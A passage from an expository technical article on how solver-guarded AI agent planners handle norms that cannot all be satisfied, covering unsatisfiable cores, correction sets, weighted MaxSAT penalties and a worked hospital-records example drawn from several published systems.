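# Infeasible and Conflicting Norms in Solver-Guarded Agent Planning

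## When no plan satisfies every rule

In a solver-guarded planner, a language model or another planning program proposes a course of action, and a logic solver checks it against rules, or norms, written as formulas. A norm states what an agent must, must not or may do. An airline might let such an agent cancel bookings, or a hospital might let one send out patients' records, provided that every action satisfies the formulas. The norms are infeasible when no available plan satisfies all of them in the present situation. The system then has to break a norm, stop, or ask someone.

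When no plan satisfies every norm, a system can penalize each broken norm and choose the plan with the smallest total penalty, rank the norms and give up the lowest, judge the conflict in context, refuse to act, or pass the decision to a person. Relaxation means dropping or weakening norms until some plan becomes acceptable. A program that relaxes norms automatically also chooses which ones to relax, and critics object that its designers never approved that choice. How far this objection holds depends partly on what the solver reports and leaves out when it fails.

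### From written rules to a solver's answer

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) first translates a written policy into formulas for a solver. In one airline policy, an agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has not yet flown any of its flights. A language model drafts the formula for this rule. It requires every call to the cancellation tool to come after a call, on the same reservation, to the tool that checks for flown flights, and that earlier call must have returned "true". People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the drafts and write any missing formulas by hand. They look for rules that govern changes to stored data and leave a trace in the sequence of tool calls, so a rule about courtesy would not reach the solver.

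Next the planner writes its plan as a small branching program. A program verifier called Dafny checks that every tool call receives valid inputs, that the plan never gets stuck, and that every path obeys the policy. A plan that skips the flown-flights check fails before any tool has run, and the planner gets a diagnosis and tries again. If it uses up its attempts, the system runs the best partly verified plan, and a monitor blocks any single call that would break a rule. The combination let through no violations on 207 test tasks.

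Agent-C, the system presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), checks one tool call at a time. It adds the proposed call to the record of past calls, then passes that record and the norms to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas about numbers, times and other structured data can all be true together. If the solver returns "satisfiable", the call goes through. Otherwise the language model must produce another call, and after a fixed number of failures the system returns an error message.

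A solver can also compute the plan itself. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a travel planner in which a language model turns a traveller's request into constraints on dates, flights and budget, and the solver Z3 searches for values that meet them all. Those values become the itinerary if Z3 returns "satisfiable". If it returns "unsatisfiable", it also supplies a set of constraints that cannot all be met together.

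A rejected proposal is much weaker evidence that no valid plan exists than a failed search. When Soteria or Agent-C rejects a proposal, this shows only that the proposal breaks a rule, and even after ten rejections an eleventh plan might pass. Z3 searches every plan that the encoding allows, so if the encoding is correct and the search finishes (Hao and colleagues stop it after thirty minutes), a result of "unsatisfiable" proves that no plan satisfies every rule.

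*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) defines what such a proof has to establish. It describes a "moral problem" as a triple (Ω, γ, s₀), where Ω is a set of values written as formulas about how events unfold over time, γ is the action theory, which describes what each action changes, and s₀ is the starting state. The values need not be moral in the everyday sense, and "do not leave doors open" counts as one. The problem is a moral conflict if no plan of any length, carried out from s₀, satisfies every value in Ω. Deciding whether a problem is a conflict is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and nobody knows a method that is fast in general. A guard with limited time and memory will therefore sometimes stop before it has either found a plan that satisfies every value or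 proved that none exists.

### Four causes of the same answer

Even when the proof is complete, an "unsatisfiable" result can have four causes. The norms may contradict each other. They may be consistent but impossible to satisfy together in the current situation with the available tools. The agent may lack a fact it needs. Or the formula may not match the meaning of the written rule.

*Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2025) gives the fullest classification. The table lists the paper's categories with examples from a hospital office, although the paper's own test cases involve a drone ship at sea.

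| Category | Cause of the conflict | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiability: infeasibility | Two constraints prescribe directly contradictory behaviour | "Copy every letter to the family doctor"; "copy no letter to anyone" |
| Unsatisfiability: incommensurability | Constraints appeal to values with no common unit of measure | Privacy against speed of treatment |
| Mutual exclusivity: resource contention | Required actions compete for too little time or space | Two urgent calls, one operator |
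| Mutual exclusivity: causal preclusion | Meeting one constraint changes the world so that another becomes impossible | Wiping a laptop destroys the log that the auditors must see |
| Uncertainty: epistemic | The agent lacks knowledge about the world | A signed consent form may or may not be in a paper file |
| Uncertainty: probabilistic | Outcomes depend on chance | A courier may or may not arrive in time |

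"Unsatisfiability" in this table is narrower than a solver's "unsatisfiable", which a solver also returns when there are two calls and one operator. Incommensurability alone never makes a solver return "unsatisfiable". Formulas are true or false and carry no units, so the lack of a common measure matters only when the norms can't all be satisfied. The table omits mistranslation because it is a fault in the formulas, and the norms themselves may be sound.

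Grandi and colleagues classify conflicts by what a designer would have to change to remove them. A logical conflict persists for every starting state and every action theory, so only changing the norms will remove it. A physical conflict persists for every starting state under the given action theory. Suppose an agent must send a fresh report every evening and must never write to the archive, but its only sending tool also files a copy there. This conflict is physical because it occurs in every starting state but could be removed by changing the tool. All remaining conflicts depend on the starting state. To diagnose a conflict, a designer can delete the facts about the present situation and run the solver again. If the answer is still "unsatisfiable", the fault lies in the norms, their translation or the tools.

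Jones and colleagues observe that designers can deal with contradictory constraints more easily before deployment, but nobody can foresee every situation that will make sound constraints impossible to satisfy. This is right, but a consistency check before deployment catches less than one might expect, because most norms are conditional. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, give the example of a driverless car that must move right if an emergency vehicle approaches from behind and must not move right if a cyclist is there. A solver given only these two norms returns "satisfiable", since the car can comply with both on an empty road. The norms conflict only when the emergency vehicle and the cyclist are present together, so somebody has to think of that combination to find the conflict in advance.

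Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic also allows norms to conflict without making the formulas contradictory. It treats "moving right is obligatory" and "moving right is forbidden" as statements separate from whether the car moves, so both can be true at once and the system can still work out which norms each decision would break. If the designer instead encoded the norms as plain statements about the plan, "the car moves right" and "the car does not move right", the set would be contradictory and nothing useful could be inferred from it.

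The car may detect the ambulance but have no information about a cyclist. Staying put then certainly breaks the duty to make way, while moving right may break the prohibition. Engesser and Ciabattoni assume the worst and give the prohibition the heavier penalty, so the car stays where it is. If the lane was empty, moving right would have broken neither norm, and the conflict arose only because the car lacked information. They remove this conflict by rewriting both norms in terms of what the car believes. The duty to move right now applies only when the car believes that an ambulance is approaching and has ruled out a cyclist, and the prohibition applies whenever it has not ruled one out, so the two norms never apply together. Writing the duty this way means deciding that mere doubt about a cyclist cancels the duty to make way, but once that decision is part of a formula, it no longer looks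 like a choice between norms.

Norms can be mistranslated when they are formalized for the solver. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and identifies specification as the field's bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models' translations into a standard planning notation were usually well formed, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. This range is a poor guide to any current model's error rate, because it comes from a single benchmark and the review gives its lowest grade of certainty to seven of its nine main claims. It does show that well-formed output is weak evidence of a correct translation. If "relatives are not rung at night" becomes "relatives are not rung", the solver will report daytime conflicts that the real norm does not create. It is worse to loosen a norm by mistake, because the solver may then approve a plan that breaks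 the real one. For example, if a consent rule is translated as "somebody has asked for consent", a plan can satisfy the norms and still release records without consent.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a checker that already distinguishes some of these causes when it compares a language model's statements with a policy in logical form. According to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding*, the result "impossible" can mean that the premises are logically incorrect or that the policy conflicts with itself. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckSatisfiableFinding* describes a separate result for claims that could be true or false depending on assumptions missing from the input, and AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckTranslationAmbiguousFinding* covers input that has several valid logical readings. The product checks statements rather than plans, but the same distinctions would help an agent's supervisor decide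 whether to look for a rule to give up, because the rules conflict, or to check the records, because consent is unknown.

### Why prohibitions alone seldom conflict

An agent can usually satisfy any number of prohibitions by doing nothing. The model of Grandi and colleagues includes an action called skip. Suppose that skip changes nothing and that every norm has the form "never p", where p is false at the start. Skipping forever keeps each p false, so a compliant plan exists. Infeasibility normally needs an obligation, or a goal that the agent may not abandon.

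Their example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air-horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. The robot can satisfy both "never be dangerous" and "never annoy anyone" by waiting in the corridor. If it must also arrive without delay, no plan satisfies all three requirements, even far from the theatre.

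Some guards take advantage of this. The contract for Soteria's cancellation plan accepts either a reservation the agent has cancelled or one left unchanged because the policy did not permit the request. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) goes further by turning every obligation into a permission. If a patient tells their agent "You must share my medical records with my children", the agent is allowed to share them when a plan to do so comes up, but it forms no intention to share them. This design avoids infeasibility by not testing whether the agent meets its obligations, so an agent that neglects all of them will pass.

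Agent-C has formulas for duties. An "after" rule can require an agent that opens a file to close it later, and an "exists" rule can require that a certain call occur at some point. An agent that makes no calls breaks the "exists" rule, and if the language model tries to end a session while a duty may still be outstanding, the system records an error instead of a safe ending. Even without duties, an agent can break a prohibition by doing nothing when its environment changes on its own. If a car is already rolling toward an obstacle, skipping an action won't prevent a collision. Similarly, if a record is already on the screen, an agent that does nothing will break the rule "never leave a record on an unattended screen."

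### Four norms and three plans

Take an agent that works in a hospital's records office. It is eleven at night, and surgeons at another hospital will operate on an unconscious patient at six in the morning. They have asked for the patient's record. The office has four norms:

- D: the record arrives before the operation.
- C: the office sends no record without recorded consent.
- L: staff and agents discuss personal details only on recorded lines.
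- Q: nobody rings relatives at night.

No consent is on file. The patient's daughter could consent, but only by telephone, and the office's recorded line closes in the evening. The rules make no exception for emergencies. That leaves three plans worth considering.

| Plan | Norms it breaks |
|---|---|
| Send now | C |
| Telephone first, then send | L and Q |
| Wait until the morning | D |

Let s stand for "the record arrives in time", c for "the office has recorded consent before sending" and t for "the agent telephones the daughter tonight". D is s, and C is s → c (if the record goes, there is consent). A call is the only way to get consent in time tonight, so c → t also holds. Any call tonight would be a night call on an unrecorded line, so L and Q both require ¬t (no call). D and C together imply c, and c implies t, which contradicts both L and Q. On an ordinary weekday the office could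 ring at ten in the morning on the recorded line and satisfy all four norms, so the conflict comes from the situation. In the terms of Jones and colleagues, it is mainly contention over time.

Before the solver runs, the designer has to mark each formula as a hard constraint, which every accepted plan must satisfy, or a soft constraint, which a plan may break at a stated penalty. The facts have to be hard, since accepting a penalty cannot reopen the recorded line. Engesser and Ciabattoni likewise hold the facts and the range of possible decisions fixed, and attach a penalty to breaking each norm. If the designer of the records agent makes D, C, L and Q hard as well, the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the agent has no plan. If the designer makes any of them soft, the agent may break it, however large the penalty.

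### Cores and correction sets

An unsatisfiable core is a set of norms that cannot all be satisfied together, and it is minimal if removing any one of them makes the rest of the core satisfiable. A correction set is a set of norms whose removal makes all the remaining norms satisfiable, and it is minimal if removing only some of the set would not be enough. The conversational planning tool in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses cores to answer the user's question "Why is the task unsolvable?" and correction sets to answer "How can I make the task solvable?"

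The correction sets for the records office can be read from the table of plans. A set of norms is a correction set exactly when some plan breaks no norms outside it. The minimal correction sets are {C}, {D} and {L, Q}, and no proper subset of any of them is enough. If only L is removed, for example, sending now still breaks C, telephoning breaks Q and waiting breaks D.

The cores follow from which norms each plan breaks. A set of norms is unsatisfiable only if every plan breaks at least one of them. "Send now" breaks only C and "Wait" breaks only D, so every core contains both C and D. "Telephone first" breaks L and Q, so every core also contains at least one of those. The minimal cores are therefore {D, C, L} and {D, C, Q}. D appears in both, as the argument about inaction predicts, because it is the only obligation among the four. Without it, the agent could wait until morning and break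 no norm.

We can also derive the minimal correction sets without a table of plans, using the two minimal cores supplied by the solver, {D, C, L} and {D, C, Q}. A correction set must remove at least one norm from each core, or an unsatisfiable group would remain. D and C each belong to both cores, so removing either one is enough. The only other minimal choice is to remove both L and Q. A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one member with every set in the family. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2021) credits work by Reiter in 1987 and by Liffiton and Sakallah in 2008 for the general theorem that the minimal correction sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal cores, and the minimal cores are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal correction sets.

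*Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017) describes a program called CAMUS that uses the theorem by first computing every minimal correction set and then deriving every minimal core from them. On hard problems, CAMUS often failed to finish the first stage and produced no cores, while another program called MARCO produced some.

Minimal cores and correction sets can be numerous. Ten separate pairs of clashing norms make ten minimal cores and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal correction sets, because either norm in each pair can be dropped. Fouilhé and colleagues asked 131 volunteers to plan an afternoon of family activities with 19 goals, which produced 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. The volunteers could question the system about these for up to 15 minutes, and 19 volunteers found the best achievable set of goals.

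It is common to ask the solver for one core and work from that. Hao and colleagues take the core that Z3 returns and have a language model suggest a change to the request. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) does much the same to repair a language model's contradictory answers. The core may not be minimal, because under the usual definition, restated in *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (2025), any unsatisfiable subset is a core.

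In the records office, a single core leaves out a relevant norm. Suppose the solver reports {D, C, L}. A reader will conclude that the office can resolve the conflict by giving up any one of punctual delivery, consent or the recorded line. That is correct for D and C but not for L, because a call on an unrecorded line would still wake the daughter at night and violate Q, which the report omits. If the solver reports {D, C, Q} instead, the report omits L. Either report therefore lists only one of the two norms that telephoning would violate.

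Running the solver again after each concession reveals the hidden norm, but only after the first waiver has been granted. Suppose the office waives L and the second run returns {D, C, Q}. The supervisor now learns everything the call would require, decides against it, and waives C instead. The record goes out without consent, and the waiver of L has achieved nothing, though it remains in force unless someone remembers to withdraw it. Step-by-step repair can therefore give up more than any minimal correction set contains. Multiple causes are not rare in practice. Of 39 infeasible travel requests that Hao and colleagues collected, 12 failed for one reason, 18 for two, 8 for three and 1 for four. Their repair loop still made most infeasible requests solvable, but a traveller who gives up non-stop flights and then finds that the budget is also too small has lost less than a patient whose privacy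 rules were waived needlessly.

### The fewest norms, or no norm needlessly

A complete list of minimal correction sets does not settle which one to choose. Grandi and colleagues distinguish two senses of "minimal", both defined by the values that the agent keeps. A relaxation is minimal by inclusion if the agent could not keep another norm in addition to those it already keeps. It is minimal by count if no other relaxation keeps more norms. All three correction sets of the records office are minimal by inclusion, since none gives up a norm needlessly. Only {C} and {D} are minimal by count, because telephoning requires giving up two norms and each alternative requires giving up one. Grandi and colleagues prove that minimality by count always implies minimality by inclusion, but the example shows that the converse is false.

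Minimality by inclusion is hard to object to. If one plan satisfies every norm that another satisfies and at least one more, the norms give no reason to prefer the other. Counting broken norms is a much stronger principle, with consequences the hospital may not have intended. It rules out the telephone call, which many people would think the most decent of the three plans, because the drafters wrote two sentences about telephoning. If they had written one sentence, "ring relatives only by day and on a recorded line", the call would have broken one norm and tied with the other plans. If they had split the consent rule into one clause for obtaining consent and one for logging it, sending now would have broken two norms and waiting would have been the sole winner. Neither edit changes what the office requires of anyone, and under inclusion all three plans stay on the list in every version.

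Inclusion has that stability, but it rarely settles which relaxation to choose, and counting sometimes fails to settle it too. Grandi and colleagues imagine an agent that can satisfy "do not kill humans" or "do not leave the door open", but not both. Each relaxation gives up exactly one norm, so the two are equally good under both kinds of minimality. To prefer leaving the door open, the system needs information that the formulas do not contain, such as a weight on each norm or a ranking among them.

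## Minimising the total penalty for broken rules

A designer can give each norm a weight, which is the penalty for breaking it, and have the planner choose the plan with the smallest total penalty. Suppose the hospital gives a weight of 8 to timely delivery (D), 5 to consent (C), 4 to the recorded line (L) and 2 to the ban on night calls (Q). Sending the record now breaks C, for a penalty of 5. Telephoning first breaks L and Q, for a total of 6, and waiting breaks D, for a penalty of 8. The agent therefore sends the record without consent.

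One advantage of this method is that the agent has a plan at eleven at night, whereas with four hard norms it would have only the result "unsatisfiable". Another is that an auditor who reruns the case with the same norms, facts and weights will get the same minimum cost, though not always the same plan, since two plans may tie. A language model that weighs the norms afresh each time does not guarantee this. *U-Define* (2026) proposes a planner in which a formal verifier enforces the hard constraints and a language model handles soft preferences, which makes the soft part more adaptable but harder to reproduce.

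Anyone can also read the weights, so a patients' representative who sees a 5 beside consent and an 8 beside delivery knows what to object to. Because every weight is positive, a plan that breaks all the norms another plan breaks, plus one more, has a higher total penalty. The plan with the lowest total penalty therefore never breaks a norm needlessly, and the norms it breaks always form a minimal correction set. Step-by-step repair from single cores can't guarantee this.

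### Weighted partial MaxSAT and MaxSMT

Solvers for this problem work on clauses. A clause joins simple statements, or their negations, with "or". *Towards a Better Understanding of (Partial Weighted) MaxSAT Proof Systems* (2020) defines a weighted clause as a pair (C, w), where w is a non-negative integer or infinity. The clause is hard if w is infinite and soft otherwise. Let F be a collection of weighted clauses and X an assignment of true or false to every variable. The cost F(X) is the sum of the weights of the clauses that X makes false, and the problem is to find

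MaxSAT(F) = min over X of F(X).

The full name is weighted partial MaxSAT, where "partial" means that some clauses are hard. If no assignment satisfies all the hard clauses, the minimum penalty is infinite and there is no plan. Every norm that a designer makes hard therefore weakens the guarantee that the agent always gets a plan.

MaxSMT has the same objective as MaxSAT but allows any formula that an SMT solver can handle. Given hard formulas H and soft formulas φ₁, …, φₘ with weights w₁, …, wₘ, the solver looks for variable values that satisfy H and minimise the total weight of the false φᵢ. A designer can therefore write "arrival time < 06:00" directly, whereas MaxSAT needs a yes-or-no variable for "the record arrives in time".

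Five weighted clauses encode the records office example, where s again stands for timely arrival, c for recorded consent and t for a call tonight.

| Clause | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| ¬c ∨ t | Consent tonight requires a call | ∞ |
| s | D | 8 |
| ¬s ∨ c | C | 5 |
| ¬t | L | 4 |
| ¬t | Q | 2 |

### Turning a norm into a soft clause

The norms of the records office are simple enough to write as single clauses, but many norms have conditions attached, and some depend on what the agent believes. Engesser and Ciabattoni give a general translation. For each norm n, they write a violation condition. An obligation is violated when it is in force, its condition holds and the required thing does not happen. A prohibition is violated when it is in force, its condition holds and the forbidden thing happens. Where the agent's beliefs already settle part of the violation condition, they replace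 that part with "true" or "false", which leaves a formula about the agent's decisions alone. They then introduce a new variable zₙ, add a hard constraint that makes zₙ true exactly when that formula is true, and add the soft clause ¬zₙ with the norm's weight.

The hard constraint stops the solver from avoiding the penalty by setting zₙ to false. The extra variable also ensures that each norm is penalised only once. A complicated norm may turn into a dozen clauses, and if each clause carried the norm's full weight, a single breach could incur several times the penalty the designer intended.

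In their driverless car example, the calculation uses the car's beliefs. The car knows that an emergency vehicle is coming but not whether a cyclist is there. The duty to move right has weight 1 and the prohibition has weight 2.

| Decision | Cost if the lane is empty | Cost if a cyclist is there | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Engesser and Ciabattoni call a decision subjectively optimal if it has the lowest worst-case cost over all the situations that fit the agent's beliefs, and objectively optimal if it has the lowest cost given the actual facts. Here staying is subjectively optimal whatever the facts are, but if the lane is empty, moving right is objectively optimal. They reject judging decisions by their best case as unrealistic, and by their average as unjustified, since the possible situations need not be equally likely. Because the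 car judges by the worst case, it stays put even if a cyclist is very unlikely. A car that minimised expected cost would move right whenever the chance of a cyclist was below one half.

Their reduction to MaxSAT does not cover this version of the example, because the car has to find the decision whose maximum cost over the possible facts is smallest, and a MaxSAT solver only minimises. The reduction works when the problem is "local" and "decision-sound". In a local problem, the agent's beliefs determine whether each norm exists, each norm's condition is a statement about those beliefs, and each norm's content is either up to the agent or something the agent has a definite belief about. In a decision-sound problem, the agent has at least one possible decision, and every possible decision is consistent with the facts and norms. Under these conditions the translation takes polynomial time, and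 the solver's optimal assignments give exactly the subjectively optimal decisions. If the agent also has no false beliefs about the fixed facts, these decisions are objectively optimal too.

Engesser and Ciabattoni encode the rewritten version, in which the duty lapses whenever the car cannot rule out a cyclist. Both norms have weight 1. The violation formula for the duty reduces to "false" and the one for the prohibition reduces to r, "the car moves right", so staying incurs a penalty of 0 and moving a penalty of 1. Because the two norms never apply together, any other positive weights would give the same answer. If the duty instead depended only on the belief that an emergency vehicle is coming, the conflict would return and the problem would stay local. The violation formulas would then be ¬r for the duty and r for the prohibition, and with weights 1 and 2 respectively, the solver would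 choose to stay, with a penalty of 1.

Weights work better than hard constraints for duties that arise only after a breach. Suppose the hospital adds a norm that anyone who sends a record without consent must tell the patient afterwards, and gives it weight 1. The total penalty for sending the record without consent is then 5 if the sender tells the patient and 6 otherwise. Engesser and Ciabattoni point out that this works for any positive weights, because breaking both norms always carries a larger penalty than breaking only the main one. They leave implementing the translation and testing how well it scales to future work.

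### How a solver finds the cheapest plan

A program could try all eight assignments of the three variables in the records office. Real problems have far too many assignments for that, and one successful family of solvers uses unsatisfiable cores to avoid trying them all. *Unsatisfiable Cores for Constraint Programming* (2013) describes the algorithm WPM1, which starts by treating every soft clause as hard. If an ordinary satisfiability solver then fails, it returns a core. Every assignment breaks at least one clause in that core, so every plan's total penalty is at least the smallest weight in the core. WPM1 adds this weight to a lower bound, rewrites the problem to subtract the same amount from the penalty for one broken clause in the core, and calls the solver again. When the solver finally succeeds, the total penalty of its assignment equals the lower bound, so the assignment is optimal.

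In the records office, suppose the first core is {D, C, L}. L has the smallest penalty, 4, so the lower bound rises to 4, and 4 points of the penalty for each norm in the core are covered. The next core is {D, C, Q}. C has only 1 uncovered point, so the lower bound rises by 1 to 5.

| Stage | Lower bound | D left | C left | L left | Q left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
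| After core {D, C, L} | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| After core {D, C, Q} | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Sending now breaks only C, and the two steps have already counted all 5 points of its penalty. The solver accepts this plan and returns a total penalty of 5. Telephoning would add the 1 point left on Q's penalty, and waiting would add the 3 points left on D's, for totals of 6 and 8. If the solver had found {D, C, Q} first, the lower bound would have risen to 2 and then to 5, with the same result.

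It is better to split a weighted clause only when it appears in a core, and to split off just the smallest weight in that core, than to replace the clause with copies. *Algorithms for Weighted Boolean Optimization* (2009) notes that if a clause of weight 8 were replaced with eight copies, the solver would find the same core over and over. *Solving MaxSAT by Successive Calls to a SAT Solver* (2016) adds a refinement that gives the solver the heaviest clauses first, because cores made of heavy clauses raise the lower bound faster. With the hospital's weights, the solver gets D alone, then D and C, then D, C and L, so the first core it finds is {D, C, L}. In the worst case, the refinement needs more calls to the solver than the plain algorithm.

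These programs have had a long time to mature. *The MaxSAT Evaluation 2026* (Berg, 2026) announced the 20th edition of a solver competition that began in 2006. *An Efficient Core-Guided Solver for Weighted Partial MaxSAT* (Pan, 2025) reports that a core-guided solver took the top two places in the exact weighted category in 2024. The methods are still improving. *Core-Guided Linear Programming-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (Katsirelos, 2025) restated one core-guided algorithm as a way of computing bounds from a linear program, and the resulting solver beat the best existing ones on the latest competition problems.

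Even mature MaxSAT solvers contain errors. Paxian and Biere (2026), in *MaxSAT Fuzzing and Delta Debugging*, generated millions of random problems over 100 hours and found previously unknown failures in almost all of 43 competition solvers. Some solvers crashed, and others reported the wrong minimum penalty. When the 2024 competition made the failing cases a compulsory test, average failure rates fell by more than half. Some solvers now output a proof that a separate program can check, and *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) extends this to branch-and-bound algorithms. However, Paxian and Biere found a solver whose proof passed its own checker even though another solver had an answer with a lower penalty.

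Such errors pose a limited danger to an agent's guard, because a second program can easily check that a plan satisfies the hard constraints and add up its penalties before the agent acts. Nobody can quickly check whether another plan has a lower total penalty. A faulty solver may therefore make the agent break more norms than necessary, but a guard that repeats the easy checks will still reject any plan that violates a hard constraint.

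### Penalties over time and under uncertainty

In the records office, the agent breaks each norm once or not at all. A robot that works all day can break the same norm many times, and the outcomes of its actions are uncertain. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) developed an early version of penalty minimisation for such cases in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*. They write norms in temporal logic, which can express "always" and "until", and let the agent suspend any norm for a time step for a penalty equal to the norm's weight. Penalties are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. The agent chooses the behaviour with the lowest expected total penalty.

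The test case is a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four weighted norms: keep the rooms clean (1), do not interrupt people who are talking (5), do not get damaged (200), and do not let humans get injured (40,000). When the robot finds a puddle that would damage it, it waits three steps for the water to evaporate, for a total penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 instead of 200. When it finds broken glass, a person has a one-in-eight chance of walking into the room at each step, so leaving the glass for a single step carries an expected penalty of 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. The robot therefore vacuums up the glass and incurs the penalty of 200 for damage.

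In another scenario the robot can warn the person, who may be on the telephone. It interrupts the call and then leaves the glass on the floor. The expected penalty is 3.96 for the interruption and 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 for a floor that stays dirty forever, which together is less than the 200 for damage. This decision depends on the discount factor as much as on the norms. With a factor of 0.996, the penalty for the dirty floor would be 250, and the robot would incur a smaller penalty by vacuuming up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz call discounting future violations debatable, but use it to keep the totals finite. Their method also takes time exponential in the number of norms.

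Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, plan for the worst case instead of the expected one. Their agent has already learned a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error, and the designer wants to add a norm without retraining it. They use answer set programming, in which a programmer describes a problem with logical rules and a solver computes the solutions. Penalties appear as "weak constraints", the counterpart of soft clauses. For a norm Φ and a penalty p(Φ, s, t) for violating it in state s at time t, they look for a policy π that achieves

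min over π of max over σ of Σ p(Φ, sₜ, t),

where σ ranges over every course of events that could follow if the agent adopts π, and the sum runs over all future times. If several policies have the same worst case, the agent takes the one closest to what it learned.

Solving this exactly is too slow for an agent that has to react, so Adam and Eiter plan only k steps ahead, within a limited distance of the agent, and plan again as it moves. The solver guesses a sequence of actions and checks it against every way the environment might behave. In their experiments, they combine penalties with the agent's learned rewards in a single total, so the agent can still act when no compliant plan exists.

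One experiment uses a game on a 100 × 100 grid where the agent should reach a target without stepping on plants or on frogs, which move. The original agent killed an average of 4.00 plants and 2.80 frogs per game. Planning four steps ahead within a radius of three cells cut this to 0.96 plants and 0.78 frogs, and took about half a second per decision on average. Planning six steps ahead within a radius of five cells gave 1.02 plants and 0.66 frogs, but took 6.5 seconds per decision and 55 seconds to start. In Pacman, with a norm against eating ghosts, the original agent ate 2.28 ghosts per game on the largest board. The best setting cut this to 0.03 and raised wins from 81% to 88%, although the average score fell from 2,581 to 2,212. The average planning time never exceeded 54 milliseconds.

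Their third experiment includes a case where the norms are infeasible. A network router that can cache 18 items must not discard high-priority content too early or keep low-priority content too long. In four of five scenarios, the planner reduced early discards to zero. In the fifth, it only reduced them from 95 to 88 because there were more high-priority requests than the cache could hold. The agent still kept working and reduced low-priority violations from 271 to 52, as the method is designed to do when the norms are infeasible.

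*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) adds penalties to a language for writing policies. It builds on *A Framework for Defining Behavior Modes in Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Inclezan, Harders and Tummala), in which the controller sets the agent's attitude to compliance. Under the riskiest attitude in the earlier work, the agent took the shortest plan and ignored the rules, so running a red light counted as no worse than driving slightly too fast. Tummala and Inclezan give each rule a penalty of 1 to 3 points and list the broken rules with the total, so a person can see where the points came from.

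They test this on a simulated car that has to cross a small town. In non-emergency mode, the car minimises penalties first and travel time second, and it finds a route with no violations that takes 67 units of time. In emergency mode, it reverses these priorities. The trip then takes 30 units, but the car drives into a "Do not enter" street and breaks the speed limit on all four stretches of road, for a total of 15 penalty points. On the last stretch it drives at 85 mph where the limit is 25. Speeding penalties stop rising at 20 mph over the limit, so the penalty is no higher than it would be at 45 mph.

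In emergency mode, the car puts saving any amount of time ahead of avoiding any number of penalty points, so neither the 3-point scale nor a larger penalty could protect pedestrians. Tummala and Inclezan use a penalty of 50 points to mark rules that protect people, and add a hard constraint against breaking those rules. The car then stops for pedestrians even in an emergency. If every option harms somebody, the hard constraint leaves the car without a plan, and they mention that designers could soften it for such dilemmas. Run times in the town ranged from about 4 to 19 seconds, and an improved version took between 3 and 6 seconds.

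### Where the numbers come from

Nobody knows how many night calls equal one breach of consent, yet in all these systems the answer can decide what the agent does. If the hospital had given consent a weight of 7 instead of 5, its agent would have telephoned the daughter. A committee that meant only that consent matters more than the recorded line and less than the operation could have chosen either number.

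The published systems show this difficulty. Besides a penalty for each dead frog, Adam and Eiter needed a penalty for plans that returned to an earlier position, a reward for reaching the target, and heavier penalties for earlier violations than for later ones. Tummala and Inclezan chose their 3-point scale as an illustration and expect experts in ethics and traffic regulation to set the real values. Weights also don't carry over from one system to another. Engesser and Ciabattoni apply a norm's penalty once per decision, while Kasenberg and Scheutz apply it for every time step in which the agent suspends the norm, so a weight of 5 has a different effect in each system.

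Defenders of weights can reply that the exact numbers matter less than they seem to, because the solver only compares totals. In the records office, the solver chooses to send now whenever C is less than both D and L + Q. If the other weights stay the same, any value of C below 6 gives the same plan. The system can also report the margin of the decision, here one point, and a supervisor can treat narrow margins with suspicion.

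Designers can also start from judgments about cases and work back to the weights. If the hospital's ethics committee decides that the agent should telephone in this case, then L + Q < C and L + Q < D. Each further case adds more inequalities, and a solver can find weights that satisfy them all or prove that none exist. Suppose the committee also considers a daytime case where the recorded line is out of order, and prefers sending without consent to using another line. This means C < L, but no positive weights for the four norms satisfy both C < L and L + Q < C. The committee can then change one of its judgments or add a norm that explains the difference between the cases.

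This reply is convincing for a handful of norms, but ten norms have 1,023 possible combinations of breaches, and a committee will judge only a few of them. The rest are compared by adding up their penalties, even where many trivial breaches together outweigh a serious one. A designer can prevent that by giving the serious norm a larger penalty than all the lesser ones combined, which amounts to ranking the norms.

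### Compromises that a sum never chooses

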